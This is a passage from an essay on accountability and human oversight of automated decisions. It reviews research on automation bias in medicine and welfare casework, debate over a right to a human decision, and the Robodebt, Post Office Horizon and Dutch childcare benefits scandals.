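Solove and Matsumi's argument applies best to systems that reduce a case to a number. A language model can read a letter from the burglar's mother and discuss what he deserves, though perhaps nobody chose how much weight it gives her letter. But unstated priorities are a problem with human judges too. Sentencing might be easier to challenge if a legislature debated the weights and wrote them into software than it is when each judge applies a private theory of punishment.

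### Who answers for a mistake

A correct decision can still fail to show someone recognition respect, but accountability matters most when a decision is wrong. Nobody can sue a computer system, punishing it would achieve little, and it will not feel ashamed of what it did.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name *responsibility gap* to a problem with machines that learn. The developer may be unable to predict what such a machine will do, and the operator may be unable to control it. It therefore seems unfair to blame either, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon attacks the wrong people, its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the commanding officer did not select the target. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that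 someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The gap is usually smaller for courts, hospitals and welfare offices, because they decide to use the system, choose what to do with its output and have time to test it. A welfare office that wrongly stops a payment owes the money whether or not anyone is to blame. The law can also make companies pay for harm without proof of fault, as it often does with defective products. But compensation doesn't give people someone to blame, and Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases in which people want to punish someone and no one deserves it. A claimant whose payment was stopped probably cares more about the money, but the parents of a child who died after a wrong diagnosis may want somebody to face them and apologise.

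People may also blame someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator nearest to an accident may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Susienka quotes a Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung applies this idea to people who supervise automated decisions.

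DWP's employees could be in this position, since they refuse advances without knowing which claimants the model picked out. It is fair to hold an employee responsible for refusing a claim without good evidence, but not for the model referring too many people of one nationality, because only the department can see that pattern. Adding a person to a process doesn't close a responsibility gap if that person can't control what they have to answer for, and it lets the deployer shift the blame to them.

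### A right to a human decision

Many governments endorse some kind of right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's supporters. Under the guidelines it describes, people review important automated decisions and have the final say. A stronger version of the right would forbid automating certain decisions, and a weaker one would let people opt out or appeal.

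Susienka supports a right to a human decision in at least some cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants public debate to settle which. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas as an ally. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises the idea that ethics is about satisfying as many human preferences as possible. In his view, the procedure for reaching a decision matters as well as the result. If so, people could have such a right even where humans decide no better than machines.

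She also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate, but Huq's 2020 analysis is closer to the opposite view. He examined four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He concluded that none justifies a general right. His case is fairly good, since machines are sometimes more accurate, and officials can also ignore people or give them poor reasons. He instead proposed a legally enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He meant it to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process, so he used "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do.

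Huq accepted limits on automation but based them on what the technology could do. Solove and Matsumi quote his view that machine decisions were "not presently appropriate" where ethical questions arise. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay about Huq's article, notes that AI has changed dramatically since 2020. Unlike Susienka's limits, Huq's would shrink as systems improved.

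In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers are keener to require human involvement when the stakes are higher, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Mistakes also do more harm in these fields. If doctors made the wrong decision for 10 percent of patients and a system did so for 6 percent, having doctors decide for 1,000 patients would mean 40 more mistakes. Susienka would have to say that respect for all 1,000 justified those extra mistakes. That might be defensible if the mistakes were minor, but having a doctor who felt responsible would be of little benefit to a patient who died from one.

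Some people would prefer a machine to decide. Susienka acknowledges that a person from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might want an AI judge, and she would not rule that out. Semler thinks that the person affected, not the person delegating, should decide whether to waive the chance to be wronged. Their arguments therefore support a right to a human decision that people can decline more strongly than they support a ban on machine decisions. If only 200 of the 1,000 patients asked for a doctor's decision, there would be about 8 extra mistakes instead of 40, and those mistakes would affect patients who had chosen to take the risk.

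A right to choose a human suits a patient deciding about treatment better than a defendant seeking bail, because releasing a defendant can put other people at risk. A defendant who could choose between a judge and an algorithm would pick whichever seemed more likely to release him, which in the Wisconsin trial would usually have been the judge. Anyone he went on to harm would have had no say in that choice. A right of appeal could correct only one kind of mistake, because defendants appeal against detention and not against release.

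### The public dispute in 2026

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him as saying that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". This standard is weaker than Susienka's, because a person can oversee a system without making each decision, but signing a letter unread would not meet it. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, the Pope also warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. He said the most urgent challenge is to find international institutions that can put such principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

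In November, the leaders of AI companies argued about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. In a February interview that Mills cited, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

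Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposes AI governing society but distinguishes this from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating such tasks could save lives, though he saw reasons to slow or stop some uses. He accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks could be consistent with his denial if he was referring to particular tasks.

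The distinction is clear for a cancer drug and much less clear for bail. Software could complete a bail decision, but that decision is also an exercise of the state's power to lock someone up. The number of cases also matters, because answering one request for a Universal Credit advance is a small task, while answering all of them comes close to running a benefits policy. People are still governing when software handles every request if officials choose the rules and can defend them to Parliament, but this is harder to say if no official can explain why the software refuses the people it does.

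## Why people trust automated advice too much

The Pope and many governments want people to oversee important automated decisions. But overseers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, makes them less likely to notice. According to Sánchez (2026), whose *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews how AI affects doctors' reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

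Suppose a welfare office gives a caseworker a system whose recommendations are right for about 98 claims in 100. At first she checks every recommendation against the file, which takes ten minutes, so she gets through 48 files a day and finds about one error. After a month she reads closely only the files that look odd, and nearly everything she approves is still right. Then the system misreads a date in an ordinary-looking file and recommends refusing the claim, and she approves the refusal. Unless the claimant appeals, she never learns that it was wrong, so she trusts the system as much as before.

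It is reasonable to trust a system that is usually right, and her employer may not want her to spend a whole day finding one error. The bias is in approving the refusal when the correct date is in front of her. A better system could make this more likely. If it were right 99.8 percent of the time, she would have to check files for about two weeks to find one error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

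The evidence on whether first impressions matter is mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. But in the paper's own experiment it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, though three may be too few to form a habit.

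### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

A caseworker makes an error of *commission* if she refuses a valid claim because the system recommended refusal. She makes an error of *omission* if she pays a fraudulent claim because the system didn't flag it.

The best-known experiment on errors of commission is a 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

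| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, and part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping them. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

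Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions. With so few readers, one or two unusually careful people could account for the difference.

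Errors of omission get less attention, partly because they are harder to study. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent when they worked unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Doing so would be dangerous with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan.

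*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) studied 51 people who assessed medical images with AI help. By the original answer key, they had accepted both the AI's false alarms and its failures to detect disease. When their answers for the 27 clearest images were compared with a radiologist's independent answers instead, every remaining case of over-reliance was a failure to notice disease that the AI had missed. Measurements of automation bias therefore depend on the quality of the answer key.

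### How much weight people give to advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. This measure is simple, but it includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only cases where the person had the right answer and changed it to follow the AI's wrong advice.

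*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter measure, counting how often experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of assessments an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

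When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI estimates 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. A weight of 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30 percent of the way towards advice, though family doctors who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 54 percent. In Rosbach and colleagues' own study, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one.

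Those weights are not obviously too high. An expert who always moves halfway towards the advice will do well if it is usually good, but will also move halfway towards bad advice. To do better, the expert would have to recognise which advice is bad.

### Effort, time pressure and blame

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 participants used tables from company reports to judge whether greenhouse-gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, were correct. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than participants who could reject one without replacing it, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who didn't have to enter a replacement, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The *International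 AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting it takes effort, but in this task the extra effort mostly changed which kind of mistake people made.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as an emission. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Even a larger bonus might not have helped, since people can't correct an error they don't understand. A deployer who blames missed errors on laziness may therefore be addressing the wrong cause.

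Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues had the experts assess half of the images under a time limit. The experts didn't abandon right answers for wrong advice more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Some earlier studies found that hurried people relied on automation more, while others found that they relied on it less.

People probably also follow automated advice to avoid blame. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes errors of commission and omission as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility to the system. An employee who wrongly overrides a recommendation has made a visible personal mistake, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action,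 and approving a recommendation can feel like doing nothing. Albright gave a similar explanation for why Kentucky's judges followed the legislature's recommendation.

The law doesn't always reward deference, though. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. This gives doctors a reason to think about the advice, if they have time.

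### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how this affects doctors, using 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

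Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the gap on those three was probably larger. It would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the other three. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

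Wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. The trial can't rule this out, because it had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Other experiments support the idea. Sánchez cites one in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, people also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm.

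If the source of the advice makes little difference, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for a general difficulty with judging advice. Bad advice does the same harm to a patient whether it comes from a colleague or a system, and much of the hospital's problem is the same too. But a system can give the same bad advice to every doctor who uses it, while a colleague advises only the few who ask.

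Experiments with planted errors may also exaggerate how much doctors defer in ordinary work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers reading doctors' notes could guess little better than chance whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but they may still have occasionally deferred to a wrong one, which would leave few traces in the notes.

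### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a system too little. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than people overall. Suppose a system misjudges 10 claims in 100 and a caseworker misjudges 20. If the caseworker ignores the system after seeing one bad error, about ten more of the next 100 claims will be misjudged.

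In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The same people can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, a series of cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them, and rejected 16.5 percent of the correct ones. The rejection figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted missing responses as rejections. Surveying staff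 about how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do with its advice.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants with a negative view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures used for scoring were wrong, which favoured suspicious participants. If a system is wrong in only two of 100 cases, hiring sceptics to check it could easily do more harm than good.

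### Training, explanations and nudges

Training is the most obvious remedy. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from faulty advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful about training. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, and in those the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for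 cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because only about half of the advice was correct, so it would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. Keeping the same answer counted as rejecting the advice, so the figure probably includes many rounds in which people had agreed with the advice from the start.

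Military training is a plausible reason why the cadets did better when the advice was wrong, but not the only one. Cadets chose to apply to West Point and the academy selected them, so they may have differed from the public before any training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had gained experience with AI. Cadets also recognised aircraft correctly 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment based on five practice rounds may not remove the whole difference.

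Explanations are another common proposal, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found that they can help. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez writes that many explanation methods only approximate what the system did, and that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction.

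An explanation probably helps only if it makes the advice easier to check. If a system recommends refusing a claim and highlights the line in the tenancy agreement it relied on, the caseworker can read that line in seconds. Three persuasive paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances could take longer to verify than the original file, and might only make the caseworker more confident.

A *nudge* slightly changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians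 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This is one of the more promising results, but besides encouraging the physicians to think, the traffic light gave them a second opinion about which recommendations were wrong. Three other models may be better at spotting an error that a researcher planted than one that ChatGPT makes naturally, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

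### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the system's, so that they have to look at the evidence and the advice can't shape their first impression. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

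Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests. In fact, its recommendations were right 90 percent of the time in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

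Average accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, that accuracy was 52 percent, about the same as chance, for people who had answered before seeing the advice, and 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted that the people who answered first would be more accurate.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the answers people gave *before* seeing the advice did not get worse. People were switching from right answers to wrong ones after seeing it. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement made them doubt themselves. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked about changes.

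Each group had only 24 people, and the groups did not differ in overall accuracy, so the study is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. A sudden fall to zero accuracy is also unusual, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. A real fault could be easier or much harder to notice.

The earlier *To Trust or to Think* (2021) was more favourable, finding that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. Its 199 participants, recruited online, chose which ingredient of a meal to replace. The difference between the tasks may matter, because people can look at a meal again and judge whether the AI's suggestion makes sense, whereas someone unsure about a faint heart murmur may learn nothing by listening again. If so, answering first mainly helps people who can tell which of two conflicting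 answers is better.

Wrong advice still misleads some people even when they answer first. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment all gave an answer before seeing the advice, and they followed nearly a fifth of the wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded people's interpretations of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

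If *r* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average change in accuracy is

13.4*r* − 4.8(1 − *r*)

This is positive whenever *r* is above about 26 percent. By this calculation, nearly any useful system would help more than it harmed, despite automation bias. For students, whose accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right, the system would have to be right more than 42 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a much better or worse system, and that all errors are equally serious. Neither is certain, and a missed fracture may matter far more than an unnecessary second scan.

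Recording people's answers before they see the system's advice is useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions, because a deployer can then count how often the advice changes a right answer into a wrong one.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a system for a long time may also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

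In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system for the procedure. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures afterwards. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

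In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The doctors might have been busier in the second period or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but comparing two short periods can't rule out every other change at the centres.

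Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a study they planned in advance, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

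| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but there was no clear difference between the two after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors performed about the same in all three phases.

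The Norwegian results make it less likely that AI always erodes skill, but they don't refute the Polish ones. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors included a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, not much smaller than the decline in Poland. The AI also didn't measurably help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Hospitals expect doctors to catch what the AI misses, and a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone will be worse at that too. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described one possible response to this loss of skill, if it is real, as "who cares if more cancer is identified". That response is reasonable as long as the AI is available and finds more than doctors did before.

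Neither study can show what will happen to doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the start. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

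## How organisations' trust in automated systems led to public failures

Automation bias affects individuals, but organisations can also trust a system too much. When an organisation builds that trust into its letters, contracts and staffing, an employee who doubts the system's output may have no way to act. Official inquiries have documented this in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands. The evidence on wrongful arrests in the United States and on a set of AI tests in 2026 is thinner, but it involves much more advanced software.

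### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and people receive less in fortnights when they earn more. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that their report was correct, and demanded repayment if they did not.

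Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total and the division are both correct, but she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. If earning that much would have cut her benefit by A$500 a fortnight, her false debt is A$6,500, and the department's 10 percent penalty raises it to A$7,150. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For others it tended to overstate what they owed, because people mostly claim benefits when they have little work, and averaging moves earnings from other fortnights into the ones when they were claiming.

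The department had compared tax records with reported income for years, but only to decide whom to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted employers if necessary. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy alone was enough to raise a debt, according to the royal commission's report, which is reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

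Officials had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that it might conflict with the law, which bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40 percent of people got in touch after receiving a letter. Failing to reply was poor evidence of a debt, since someone who owed nothing could miss a letter just as easily as someone in debt. By late January 2017 the department had nevertheless used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Peter Whiteford, an academic who later analysed the data for the royal commission, told ANU Reporter that he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

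Officials discounted this evidence partly by keeping it from people who might have acted on it. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme followed the law, and ministers cited that conclusion against their critics for two years. Meanwhile, tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

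Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, according to an estimate in Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Two mothers who joined the legal action had sons who died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government repaid or wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion, according to the royal commission, including A$746 million repaid to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and one other official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that four other people had not. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

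### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed subpostmasters run many of Britain's post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

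Officially, the Post Office believed that Horizon was reliable. However, Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found that a number of senior people knew of bugs in the system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports. In 2013, investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects that had affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no system-wide problem. The Post Office took that statement as support for Horizon.

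The law made it easier to discount such evidence. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. After the Law Commission recommended dropping this requirement, the courts began to presume that computers were working properly. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums the rule up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

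This gives defendants less protection than it seems to. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants are unlikely to have the evidence they need to rebut the presumption without access to the system. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall on the screen, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might explain it.

Courts have practical reasons for some presumption that computer evidence is reliable. They handle many driving offences that rely on it, and requiring an expert in each case could bring them to a halt. Most computers also work properly most of the time. But a court trying a subpostmaster needs to know whether the computer was right about the particular shortfall in question. Suppose software creates a false shortfall in only one branch in 10,000 each week. Across 12,000 branches, that comes to about 62 false shortfalls a year, and investigators will visit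 the branches where they appear. Software that is almost always right can therefore still be wrong in many of the cases that end in prosecution.

The Post Office scandal led to the wrongful prosecution of about 1,000 subpostmasters, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a court jailed her in 2010. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

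In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in 2024. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) puts redress at more than £1.7 billion by October 2026, with 87 percent of claims settled. The deadline for new claims is the following summer. Ministers also announced an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon. *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) reports a survey of people claiming from several government schemes, in which 76 percent said the process was distressing or retraumatising. The committee wants an independent body to run such schemes, because people do not trust the organisation that harmed them to decide what they are owed.

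The presumption that computer evidence is reliable has remained in place since the scandal. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a peer arguing in February that a lone defendant has little chance of detecting hidden flaws. In March, another peer complained that the bill would keep the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's record of a later debate.

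### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the office used to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, using nationality as one of the risk factors. An official reviewed the high-risk applications without knowing why the model had scored them that way.

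The office treated the mistakes it found as fraud. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), these could include filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of the parent's own share of the costs. The office stopped these parents' benefit without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid the childcare provider by €200 could therefore owe the state the full €10,000.

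By 2017 there was good evidence that this was wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of one group of families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax office, wrote an internal memo advising the office to compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. Until 2019 they could cite the country's highest administrative court, which accepted that the law required parents in this position to repay everything.

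Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whom the tax office told to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The second article also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the first puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

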